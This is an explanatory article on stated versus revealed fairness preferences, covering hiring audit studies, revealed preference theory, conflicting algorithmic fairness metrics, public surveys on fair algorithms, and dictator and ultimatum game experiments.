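# Stated and revealed fairness preferences, and which should guide AI systems

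## What stated and revealed fairness preferences are

A fairness preference is a person's ranking, by fairness, of ways to treat or reward people. Someone who thinks that equal work should earn equal pay, or that an employer should ignore an applicant's race, has one. Researchers can learn about these preferences by asking people or by watching what they choose, and the two methods do not always give the same result. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that sort or rank people, because anyone who builds one has to decide what fair treatment means, and people's statements may support a different design than their choices do.

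In a much-cited example from Milwaukee, Wisconsin, the sociologist Devah Pager sent young men with invented résumés to apply for 350 entry-level jobs. They applied in pairs of the same race, and one man in each pair claimed to have a drug conviction. Some months later, interviewers telephoned the same employers and asked how likely they would be to hire such a man. According to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, more than 60 percent said they were somewhat or very likely to, and the applicant's race did not affect their answers. When the men had actually applied, employers called back 17 percent of the white men with a record and 5 percent of the black men with one.

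The interviewer described Chad, a 23-year-old with good references who had spent a year in prison, and gave him the same race as the men who had visited that employer, so no employer compared a black Chad with a white one. Only 177 of the 350 employers answered, and Brauer, Day and Hammond point out in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?* that the 156 cases with both a usable answer and a field result contained just eleven callbacks to men with a record. So the Milwaukee figures describe employers as a group and can't show that any particular employer was hypocritical. Pager and Western (2012), in *Identifying Discrimination at Work*, make the same point about research audits in general, noting that an unbiased employer who has to pick between two equally good candidates will still pick the white one half the time. The group pattern has lasted. *Do black lives matter to employers?* reports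 that employers in Boston and Philadelphia in early 2020 responded to 24.5 percent of white applicants and 17.9 percent of similar black ones.

### Inferring a preference from a choice

A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, with nothing depending on the answer. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a choice with real consequences. The Milwaukee employers stated their preferences on the telephone and revealed them through their callbacks.

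In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their choices, because he wanted to rid economics of "utility", a quantity in people's heads that nobody could measure. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a shopper who buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y reveals that she prefers x to y. Samuelson added a consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that a shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. Later economists extended the test to longer chains of choices and showed how to construct a ranking from a limited set of purchases that passes the extended test.

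The same reasoning applies to fairness. Suppose a manager has a $900 bonus to split between two workers, one of whom produced twice as much as the other. She can pay them $450 each, or $600 and $300. If she pays them equally, she reveals a preference for equality over reward in proportion to output, at least in this case. If she faces the same options next month, after the same work, and chooses $600 and $300, she violates the weak axiom, and no single fixed ranking explains both choices.

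Samuelson also hoped, more radically, to define preference as choice, without referring to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), which treats a preference as a person's own comparative evaluation of two things. On that view, choices and answers to questions are both evidence of a preference rather than the preference itself, and either can mislead.

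An observer who misunderstands a chooser's situation can infer the wrong preference from a choice. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado, and an observer might conclude that Sam loves wasabi. To infer Sam's preference correctly, the observer needs to know what Sam believed, which other options Sam had and could afford, and whether Sam noticed them.

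All of this applies to hiring. An employer who passes over black applicants may dislike them, or may believe, rightly or wrongly, that they will be less productive on average. *The "Big Two" in Hiring Discrimination* notes that field tests have been good at proving discrimination but much less good at telling these motives apart. Either motive leads to unequal treatment, and the applicant doesn't get a call, but the two imply different things about how the employer ranks fair and unfair procedures.

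Chad also had no competitors in the telephone survey, whereas the real tester with a conviction applied alongside a partner with equivalent qualifications and a clean record. Brauer and colleagues observe that almost any employer might lean toward the partner. An employer could therefore have been sincere about Chad and still not have called the tester. That may account for part of the drop from 60-odd percent to the callback rates. It explains much less of the difference between the 17 percent rate for white men and the 5 percent rate for black men, since each man's partner was of his own race.

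Noticing is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Pager and Western describe a similar test in New York, in which a moving company turned away a black and a Latino tester because they had no moving experience. The white tester had an equivalent résumé, but the employer decided that his time at a storage company had "a little to do with moving" and asked him to come in. The employer may well have believed he was holding everyone to one standard. If so, his decisions reveal a bias, but it is a stretch to say they reveal a *preference* for treating people unequally, because he didn't notice he was doing so.

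Manners and moral rules also make it hard to infer preferences from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Read strictly, her refusal implies that she prefers no fruit to an apple. She actually wants to avoid taking the last piece, but an observer can see this only when the contents of the bowl change. Fairness preferences, too, often concern how an outcome compares with what others get or with what else was possible, so an observer who records only the item chosen can miss them.

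### Two comparisons that get confused

When people talk about a gap between saying and doing, they may have either of two comparisons in mind.

One comparison is between a hypothetical choice and a real one *on the same question*. For example, people who say they would vote for equal bonuses might vote differently if the vote decided the bonuses. Any difference arises because hypothetical answers have no consequences. People may not have thought hard about the answer, or they may show social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

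The other comparison sets a choice about one's own payoff against a judgement about other people. Here the terms are *stakeholder*, for a chooser whose own payoff depends on the choice, and *impartial spectator*, for one who divides something between others and gains nothing either way. A stakeholder who takes the larger share may agree entirely with the spectator about what would be fair, and simply want the money more. The two distinctions cross, which gives four situations:

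| | Nothing depends on the answer | The choice takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Stakeholder** | A worker says how she would want a bonus pool shared if she were in it | A worker votes on the pool that pays her |
| **Impartial spectator** | A survey respondent says how a firm should share bonuses among its staff | An outsider divides a real bonus between two strangers |

Much of the reported gap comes from comparing a survey about what is fair for people in general (bottom left of this table) with a decision that affects the chooser's own money (top right). These differ both in whether the money is real and in whether the chooser has a stake in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 percent of people favor an equal split when a survey asks about strangers, 65 percent choose it when they divide real money between strangers, and 40 percent choose it when part of the money is their own.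 Of the 30-point gap between the survey and the last choice, only 5 points come from the survey being hypothetical. The other 25 come from self-interest, and they don't show that the survey respondents were insincere.

Studies need careful design to keep these comparisons separate. Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, proposed a study that isolates the first, between hypothetical and real choices. They planned to have 1,000 online workers transcribe lines of handwriting for a base payment and then choose between schemes for sharing out a bonus, based on some mix of the quantity and quality of the work. Half the workers would choose hypothetically. The other half would make an *incentivised choice*, an experimental choice that is or may be carried out for real, because they would know that one of their votes, drawn at random, would take effect.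 Within each half, some workers would also see the results of each scheme for the whole group. All the workers would be stakeholders, since they would all have done the work and have a bonus in question, so the two halves would differ only in whether their votes could take effect. The paper reports no results. It also doesn't cover impartial spectators, so even a completed study could not show how far workers' votes depart from what they would think fair for somebody else.

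The Milwaukee study is closer to this design than its reputation suggests. Employers had a stake both on the telephone and in person, since they would have been the ones hiring. However, the two situations were not quite equivalent, because the telephone question was about Chad alone, while employers could compare an in-person applicant with others.

### Three measures of fairness

A preference for "equal treatment" is too vague to build into software. Researchers in machine learning have turned it into a number of statistical conditions, three of which come up constantly:

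- *Demographic parity*: equal selection rates across groups.
- *Equal opportunity*: equal selection rates across groups among those who are qualified.
- *Calibration*: a score or a selection means the same chance of being qualified in every group.

These fairness criteria are easier to understand as complaints. Peng and colleagues explain them in terms of wages. Equal opportunity addresses the complaint of a worker who earns less than a colleague for the same work, and calibration addresses the complaint of a worker who does more work than a colleague for the same wage. Demographic parity would address the complaint that one group earns less than another, regardless of the work each group did.

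Now suppose a program screens 100 job applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A 50 are qualified and in group B 30 are, so the groups' *base rates* are 50 and 30 percent. In both groups, the program passes 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 20 percent of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
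| Total selected, out of 100 | 50 | 38 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

Equal opportunity holds, because a qualified person has an 80 percent chance of being selected in either group. Demographic parity fails, because the program selects 50 people from A and 38 from B, a ratio of 0.76. Calibration also fails, because 80 percent of those selected from A are qualified, compared with only 63 percent of those selected from B. The program selects qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for unqualified people, but B has more unqualified applicants, so more of them are selected by mistake.

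A better design can't satisfy all three criteria. Demographic parity requires the program to select the same number of people from A and B, and calibration requires the same share of those selected to be qualified. Together, they require the program to select the same number of qualified people from each group. But A has 50 qualified people and B has 30, so a qualified person in A is less likely to be selected than one in B, which violates equal opportunity.

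In symbols, write *s* for the selection rate, *v* for the share of those selected who are qualified, *t* for the pass rate among the qualified and *p* for the base rate. Then *s* × *v* = *t* × *p* in every group. Hold *s* and *v* equal across groups while *p* differs, and *t* has to differ in the opposite direction, a result that *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states as a rule about ratios. (The one escape is a program that selects no qualified people at all.)

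It is possible to get two of the three by giving up the other. These are some of the ways to do it in the example:

| Version of the program | Selected (A, B) | Selection ratio | Pass rate of the qualified (A, B) | Selected who are qualified (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 50, 38 | 0.76 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 63% |
| Also pass 12 more unqualified people from B | 50, 50 | 1.00 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 48% |
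| Select 30 from each group, 24 of them qualified | 30, 30 | 1.00 | 48%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
| Pass 6 unqualified people from B instead of 14 | 50, 30 | 0.60 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |

Each version leaves different people worse off. Selecting 30 from each group turns away 16 qualified people in A who would otherwise have been selected. Passing fewer unqualified people from B requires a program that is more accurate for B than for A, and it widens the gap in selection rates.

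Researchers usually prove the conflict for equalised odds, a stricter condition than equal opportunity that also requires equal pass rates among the unqualified. The last row of the table breaks this condition, because 20 percent of unqualified people pass in A and under 9 percent in B. With equalised odds, even two criteria can conflict. In the best-known case, set out in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), calibration and equalised odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains that demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictor is useless, such as one that passes half of everybody at random. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) covers every finite checklist of criteria rather than particular combinations, and recovers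 the earlier results.

Even perfect prediction would not satisfy all three criteria. A program that made no errors would select the 50 qualified people in A and the 30 in B, which satisfies equal opportunity and calibration. But it would fail demographic parity, because it would select 50 percent of A and 30 percent of B. Better data can reduce some of the conflict between the criteria, but it cannot remove a difference in base rates.

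### Why someone has to choose

A *fairness target* is the measurable fairness condition that a deployed system is built and checked to meet. For the screening program, the target might be that the pass rates of qualified applicants in A and B lie within five percentage points of each other. No program can meet every condition at once, so somebody has to choose among them. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* makes the same point and concludes that designers have to argue about which condition suits a given use.

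The argument over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will re-offend, shows what happens when the choice comes late. In 2016 ProPublica objected to the score's error rates, because among people who did not re-offend, black defendants had received worse scores than white ones. Showing that the score was calibrated would not have answered this objection, because when groups re-offend at different rates, a calibrated but imperfect score must have unequal error rates of some kind.

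Leaving the program alone is also a choice, because the version "as built" meets equal opportunity and fails the other two, whether or not anyone intended that. What an operator can measure may also influence the choice. An employer soon learns how many of its hires were qualified, but to calculate the pass rate among all qualified applicants, it would also need to know how many of the people it rejected were qualified, which it may never learn.

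The mathematics doesn't determine which condition to prefer. In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington, writing about the same conflict in university admissions, suggested polling people to find out which trade-offs they would accept. Peng and colleagues take up his suggestion, but they also ask whether voters would give the same answers if those answers affected their own pay.

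## Surveys of the fairness rules people say they want

By 2018, computer scientists had begun to poll the public about fair algorithms, much as Darlington had suggested for university admissions. Most of their respondents judge hypothetical cases in which they have no stake. Some of the disagreement between the surveys comes from differences in how hard their questions are.

### Four ways to ask

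The program from the previous section screens job applicants from groups A and B. A researcher can study whether people think it is fair in several ways.

The simplest survey method is to describe a program and have people rate its fairness, say from 1 for very unfair to 7 for very fair. Ratings are quick to collect, but a respondent can rate two rules highly even if no program could follow both. In *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, Burda and van Otterloo (2026) gave 51 people twelve statements about hiring, each corresponding to a fairness metric. They found broad support for keeping sensitive attributes out of the program and for equal error rates across groups. They also used an example dataset to show that the metrics people favor can conflict in practice.

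A forced choice avoids this problem. The researcher might show respondents the program as built and the version that selects 30 people from each group, and ask which is fairer. They then have to give something up, if only hypothetically. But their answers apply only to the versions the researcher chose to show them.

Researchers can also ask respondents to choose a fairness metric, but must first explain at length what metrics such as equal opportunity and demographic parity would mean for the applicants. This choice is close to the one an engineer has to make.

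Finally, people can set a threshold. This may be the cut-off score itself or a tolerance, such as how far apart the pass rates of qualified applicants in A and B can be before the program counts as unfair. Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describe an interactive tool in which participants move an algorithm's risk thresholds and watch the fairness metrics change. They also ask whether the design of such a tool affects what people see as fair, which is a concern with all of these methods.

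### Merit and disadvantage

In an early survey, *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked American online workers about a loan officer with $50,000 to lend and two applicants who each wanted all of it. Depending on the version a respondent saw, the applicants' repayment rates were 55 and 50 percent, 70 and 40, 90 and 10, or 100 and 20. Respondents rated three decisions from 1 to 9: give everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70 and 40 percent, the proportional split gives one applicant about $31,800 and the other about $18,200.

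In March 2018, 200 people rated ways of dividing loan money between two applicants with different repayment rates. They rated a split in proportion to those rates fairer than an equal split at every pair of rates tested. They also rated it fairer than giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but not when the gap was larger.

A month later the researchers asked another 1,800 people the same question, but also told them the applicants' race. Respondents again rated the proportional split fairest. When the repayment rates were 90% and 10% or 100% and 20%, they thought it fairer to give everything to the better payer than to split equally, but only if the better payer was black. If he was white, they rated the two decisions about the same. Saxena and colleagues read this as some support for affirmative action.

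The survey's proportional rule, "calibrated fairness", is not the same as calibration. With only two applicants there are no group error rates to compare, so the survey can't help anyone choose between equal opportunity and demographic parity. The results suggest that people want rewards to rise gradually with merit, which a lender can't easily do when it must either approve or reject an application.

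Merit also came first in a survey about scholarships. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) had 480 people rate rankings of eight fictional students for awards running from $8,000 down to $1,000. Respondents preferred rankings that followed grades, even when every student in one group had better grades than every student in the other, so that ranking by grade got the worst possible score on both fairness metrics tested. Race also affected some ratings. In one version, six students of one race had the best grades and two of the other race had the worst. Ranking by grade seemed fair to 92 percent of respondents when the six were black and to 70 percent when they were white. The only other significant difference was in the opposite direction, for a ranking that few people liked in either form.

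Unlike the previous two surveys, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) asked directly about a program that openly favors a disadvantaged group. Of its 1,193 American participants, 598 read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interview and 595 about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. The "affirmative" version of the algorithm favored members of historically disadvantaged groups over people with similar records, the "discriminatory" version favored historically privileged groups, and the "fair" version treated everyone equally. A control group learned nothing about whom the algorithm favored.

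Respondents liked the equal-treatment algorithm best for both hiring and bail, and conservatives and liberals did not differ in their views of it. Respondents rated the discriminatory algorithm poorly. They rated the affirmative algorithm between the other two for hiring, but no higher than the discriminatory one for bail.

In the hiring study, the more liberal respondents were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm. But they did not rate it significantly fairer, so some may have supported it for other reasons, perhaps as a remedy for past wrongs. In the bail study, politics made no significant difference to views of the affirmative algorithm, but non-white respondents rated it fairer than white respondents did.

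Part of the disagreement is about facts. Lima and colleagues asked people which groups they considered historically marginalised. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities and several other groups, and in the bail study white respondents were less likely to name racial minorities. Some respondents first read two paragraphs about past and present discrimination in hiring or bail, but this made no significant difference to their ratings of the algorithms.

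People also agree less about equal treatment than it seems. They endorsed giving similar applicants the same chance, whatever their group, which hardly anyone objects to. But that rule doesn't settle what to do when one group has more qualified applicants than the other.

### When the groups differ, and when fairness has a cost

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked about that harder case. Their respondents read about a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one version, a model trained only on Race A patients was 88 percent accurate and one trained only on Race B patients was 78 percent accurate. Respondents then rated three possible final systems from 1 to 7: one with 88 percent accuracy for both races, one with 83 percent for both, and one with 88 percent for Race A and 78 percent for Race B.

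When the separate models were equally accurate, or when respondents had no information about them, people preferred a system that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating. Its lead over the 83-percent system was statistically significant, but its lead over the system with 88 percent accuracy for everyone did not reach the usual threshold for significance.

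This result is strange because 88 percent accuracy for everyone is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the original accuracies as a reference point. Respondents may also have doubted that a system could really reach 88 percent for Race B, though they were told to assume it did. They paid some attention to the cause of the gap. If the race with more training data also had the more accurate model, they had no clear preference among the three systems, perhaps because uneven data collection could have caused the gap. They were more willing to keep a gap that a shortage of data could not explain.

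The sample was small and unusual. The researchers recruited through a university computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists, and kept 85 of the 380 people who started the survey. They also asked about differences in accuracy as a stand-in for differences in base rates, which are harder to explain. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the public wants programs to preserve group differences.

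A larger survey made people trade fairness against accuracy. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, recruited 777 Americans and gave each one of four scenarios: prison sentencing, medical insurance, mortgages or hiring. For this trade-off, respondents chose among four versions of a program, ranging from one that strongly favored brunettes but otherwise gave correct results to one that did not favor brunettes at all but gave highly incorrect results. The two versions in between had some of each fault.

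| Scenario | Chose accuracy with strong favoritism | Chose accuracy with moderate favoritism | Total choosing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 45% | 35% | 80% |
| Insurance | 45% | 33% | 78% |
| Mortgage | 43% | 32% | 75% |
| Job | 37% | 31% | 68% |

Bosri and colleagues treat hiring as an exception, but it is a mild one. In the other three scenarios, the most accurate version was significantly more popular than it would have been if answers were evenly spread. In hiring it was not, although two-thirds of respondents still put accuracy first. The four scenarios did not differ significantly from one another on this trade-off.

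These percentages are easy to overinterpret. Respondents who wanted no favoritism at all had to accept highly incorrect results for everybody, so the answers don't show what people would choose if fairness reduced accuracy by only a few points. Many respondents also thought of accuracy as part of fairness. One wrote that removing bias by accepting widespread errors "would be a greater injustice". Favoring brunettes doesn't have the same history as favoring white applicants.

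### Letting people pick the metric

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, studied far fewer people in much more detail. They invited members of the public without AI training to use an interactive tool in sessions of nearly two hours, and analysed the choices of 26 of them. Participants considered a program that rates people's credit as good or bad. They first chose the characteristics on which the program should not discriminate. They then paired each one with a fairness metric, or made up their own, and said how far from perfect fairness the program could be before they would object.

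Participants made 128 pairings in total. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times. It requires that the program's decision about a person stay the same if only her age, for example, were different. Participants used metrics of their own 28 times, mostly by combining existing ones, and equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity, although it is among the metrics that AI developers use most. The metric equivalent to calibration was also rarely chosen. Excluding the custom combinations, it and one other metric can together account for only three pairings.

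This fits with the other surveys. Counterfactual fairness means treating a person the same whatever her group, which is roughly what both conservatives and liberals endorsed in Lima and colleagues' experiments. Burda and van Otterloo's respondents were also divided over demographic parity when groups had different base rates. But eighteen of the pairings in the credit study used a qualified form of demographic parity, which compares selection rates only among people who are similar in some relevant way, such as the size of the loan they want. So participants cared about group outcomes, but they wanted to compare similar people.

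Twenty of the 26 participants used different fairness metrics for different characteristics. Participants also worried about characteristics that no discrimination law covers. Fifteen included whether the applicant had a registered telephone, and one called using this information "just nonsense".

For the most common pairings of metric and attribute, participants' average tolerance ranged from 3.2 percent, for equal error rates between foreign and other workers, to 6 percent, for counterfactual fairness on age. These limits are tighter than the 10 percent difference AI developers often allow and the 20 percent allowed by a well-known American legal benchmark. For custom metrics, tolerances ranged from 0.5 to 40 percent.

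Twenty-six mostly young volunteers can't represent the public. The researchers also excluded four others whom a public poll would have counted. Those four rejected the premise of the exercise and thought a fair program was simply one that judged whether a person could afford the loan.

### How far to trust the answers

Respondents in these surveys had nothing at stake, and people's ratings change a good deal when they think they do have something at stake. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) studied 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Some workers saw error rates that were about the same for every group, while others saw unequal rates,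 such as 2.6 percent for men and 10.7 percent for women. The researchers then told each worker that they had passed or failed, and explained at the end that the result was random.

Failing lowered a worker's rating of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. By these estimates, workers who passed under the biased algorithm would give it a higher fairness rating than workers who failed would give the unbiased one.

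Bias still affected the workers' judgments of fairness after they learned their own result, and its effect was almost the same whether or not the analysis took passing and failing into account. But a company that asks its users whether its system is fair will partly be measuring who got what they wanted. Survey designers know about this problem. Luo and colleagues never told participants what credit rating they would have received themselves, and Alkhathlan and colleagues invented a school district so that nobody would have a stake in it. Surveying people who have no stake gives a cleaner measure of what they think is fair, but a poorer guide to how they will react when the system makes a decision about them.

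Answers also depend on the scenario. In the earlier surveys that Lima and colleagues review, people wanted equal error rates of both kinds in a program that predicts child maltreatment, but in a bail program they cared about equal rates of false alarms. Bosri and colleagues also had people trade fairness against privacy. The privacy risk was that an employee could find out whether a given person's sensitive data had been used to train the program. In the hiring scenario, 76 percent put fairness first, while in the mortgage scenario, 60 percent put privacy first. This difference is reasonable, because the sensitive fact was a criminal record in the hiring scenario and membership of a minority in the mortgage scenario, and respondents often thought an employer had good reason to know about a criminal record. But it means that nobody can apply a result from hiring to lending.

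Sensitivity to wording is harder to defend. Bosri and colleagues described bias as "favoring" a group to make it easier for people to admit that they would accept it. Several respondents then explained that favoring one group was better than marginalizing another. But when people compete for the same jobs, favoring one group marginalizes the others. If the researchers had written that the program "discriminates against people who aren't brunette", fewer respondents might well have chosen accuracy.

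Wang and colleagues found that background details could matter as much as the bias itself. Unequal error rates lowered the algorithm's rating by about 1.07 points when an outside firm had built it. They changed the rating by only about 0.1 when the company's own computer scientists had built it and the rest of the description was held at its baseline, even though women still faced the same 10.7 percent error rate.

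Some people change their answer when asked the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had volunteers decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared every time with the layout shuffled. The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. They measured how often each person departed from their own more frequent choice, which can't exceed 50 percent.

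When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, people departed from their usual choice at most 1 percent of the time. For controversial pairs, the rate was around 10 to 18 percent according to the paper's summary, and 12 to 14 percent in the larger study. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had been waiting for five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain twenty years, had been waiting for three and had no dependents. Respondents split 53 to 47 on this pair. Only five of the 52 respondents were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

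People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They were least consistent when, judging by their other answers, they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

The changes were large enough to affect a computer model of a person's values. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and compared what the models would decide for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed about 80 percent of the time, only a little more than the 73 percent for models of two different people. Models of an artificial decider that followed fixed rules agreed 89 percent of the time.

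*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies similar kidney decisions and reports that models of respondents with unstable answers become less accurate over time. If a respondent has changed her mind, a developer should use her latest answers, but if her answers vary at random, it makes more sense to average them.

Instability in individual answers is a more serious problem for a system that tries to learn each person's values from a single sitting than it is for a poll. If people waver at random, their changes largely cancel out, and a 53 to 47 split will still be close to 53 to 47 next week. Boerstler and colleagues measured the stability of individuals' answers, not of the overall result. Researchers can also hide this instability by accident. Tong and colleagues repeated two of their questions and dropped anyone whose ratings moved by more than 1.5 points on average, so the 85 people who remained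 were more consistent than the original group.

### Rules that nobody has tried

Despite these faults, surveys can ask about rules that are not yet in use. Lima and colleagues note that their affirmative hiring algorithm would probably be illegal in the United States, so there may be no American employers whose choices could show what people think of it. No lender has adopted the metrics that Luo and colleagues' participants made up. To learn what people think of such rules, researchers have to describe them and ask. Respondents can also give their reasons, which a record of choices leaves out. With two hours and a good explanation, they can think about a question that most of them have never considered.

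But none of these respondents had to live with the consequences of the rule they preferred. Those who chose accuracy over fairness were not themselves given a worse mortgage for not being brunette, and those who would tolerate a gap of only 3 percent between foreign and other workers did not lose a loan to keep it that small. Saxena and colleagues recall research on self-driving cars in which people approved of cars programmed to do the least harm overall, but said they were unwilling to buy one for themselves. Those people weren't making a real purchase either. To find out how much people will give up for a fair outcome, researchers have to offer them real money that they can keep if they choose a less fair one.

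## Economic games played for real money

Economists have offered people this choice in well over a hundred experiments, most often as one of two simple games.

### Splitting a sum with a stranger

In the *dictator game*, an experimenter pairs two strangers and gives one of them, the dictator, a sum such as $10. The dictator decides how much to pass to the other person, who has no say, and the game ends. A dictator who cared only about money would pass on nothing. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined the published experiments and found that dictators gave away 28 percent on average. About 36 percent of dictators gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half and 5 percent gave everything.

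The *ultimatum game* adds a step. A proposer offers the other player, the responder, a share of the $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

Few people play that way. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) reviewed earlier experiments, in which 60 to 80 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the money and about 3 percent of offers were below 20 percent. Responders often rejected low offers, even though doing so cost them money. The pattern held even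 in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income, though Oosterbeek and colleagues found that larger sums generally bring smaller offers and fewer rejections.

A generous offer in the ultimatum game may come from fairness or from fear of rejection. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the offer, which probably explains much of why dictators give only 28 percent while ultimatum proposers offer 40 percent.

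### Putting a price on inequality

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula to explain both the rejections and the gifts. Call a player's own payoff *x* and the other player's payoff *y*. The player's satisfaction, or utility, is

*U* = *x* − *α* × (the amount by which *y* exceeds *x*) − *β* × (the amount by which *x* exceeds *y*)

Only one of the two amounts can be above zero at a time. The weight *α* is how much the player minds being behind, and *β* is how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that *β* is at least zero, and that it is below 1 because a person with a *β* of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead.

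If a responder accepts an offer of $2 out of $10, she has $2 and the proposer has $8, so her utility is 2 − 6*α*. If she rejects it, both have nothing and her utility is zero, so she rejects the offer if *α* is greater than 1/3. More generally, she rejects any share below *α*/(1 + 2*α*), which is a third of the money when *α* is 1 and is always less than half.

When a dictator gives away a dollar, she has $1 less and the recipient has $1 more, so the gap between them narrows by $2. Narrowing the gap is worth 2*β* dollars to her, which is more than the $1 she loses if *β* is greater than 1/2, so in that case she gives. With a *β* of 0.6, keeping the whole $10 gives her a utility of 4 and splitting it equally gives her 5. With a *β* of 0.4, splitting still gives her 5 but keeping everything gives her 6, so she keeps it.

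The formula does worse with dictators than with responders. It predicts that a dictator will give either half or nothing, because each dollar she gives away affects her satisfaction equally until the shares are even. But in one experiment, about 60 percent of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt, who cite the experiment, acknowledge that such results refute the simple version of the formula, and suggest that each extra dollar of a lead bothers people more as the lead grows. A dictator would then give until her lead was small enough that she preferred to keep the next dollar.

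The formula also shows how hard it is to read a proposer's motives from an offer. To fit the ultimatum results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have an *α* of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. A proposer who cares only about money and knows these proportions can work out how much each offer would earn on average:

| Offer out of $10 | Responders who accept | Proposer keeps if accepted | Average earnings |
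|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 30% | $9.00 | $2.70 |
| $2.50 | 60% | $7.50 | $4.50 |
| $3.34 | 90% | $6.66 | $5.99 |
| $4.45 | 100% | $5.55 | $5.55 |

The most profitable of these offers is about a third of the money. A completely selfish proposer would therefore look moderately fair.

Under other rules, people who care about fairness can look completely selfish. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in four countries in which nine proposers competed to make a deal with one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting all the money. The formula predicts this whatever the players' weights, because a proposer who dislikes inequality can't prevent it by bidding less. Someone else will win, and he will still end up behind. An unequal result in a competitive market is therefore weak evidence of whether the people in it care about fairness.

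### When the players have earned the money

In these games the experimenter supplies the money and nobody has done anything to deserve more of it, so most people presumably think a fair split is half each. A dictator who gives only 20 percent is then putting her own income ahead of fairness. We can't conclude this if the players produced the money themselves, because she may believe she earned 80 percent of it.

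In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) designed a dictator game to tell these possibilities apart. They gave 96 students at a Norwegian business school about $50 each in kroner. A random draw determined whether each student's rate of return would double or quadruple any investment. The students then chose how much to invest in each of two games with different partners, so what they produced depended on both their choices and luck. Each student then saw both players' investments and rates of return and proposed how to divide the pair's total. For each student, one proposal, drawn at random from her own and her partners', took effect.

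Suppose Anna invests 200 kroner at the high rate and produces 800, while Bo invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. Three ideals of fairness divide their 1,000 kroner differently:

| Ideal | What justifies a larger share | Anna's share | Bo's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Nothing | 500 | 500 |
| Merit-based | Investing more | 667 | 333 |
| Libertarian | Producing more, for whatever reason | 800 | 200 |

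If Anna claims 800, she may be a libertarian acting on principle or an egalitarian who wants more money. That choice alone can't show which she is, but seeing more of her choices can help. In the model that Cappelen and colleagues use, a person claims her fair share plus an extra slice of the total, and the slice is smaller the more she cares about fairness relative to money. A greedy egalitarian therefore claims the same proportion of every total, while a libertarian's claim varies with the amount she produced, and the claim of someone with a merit-based view varies with the amount she invested.

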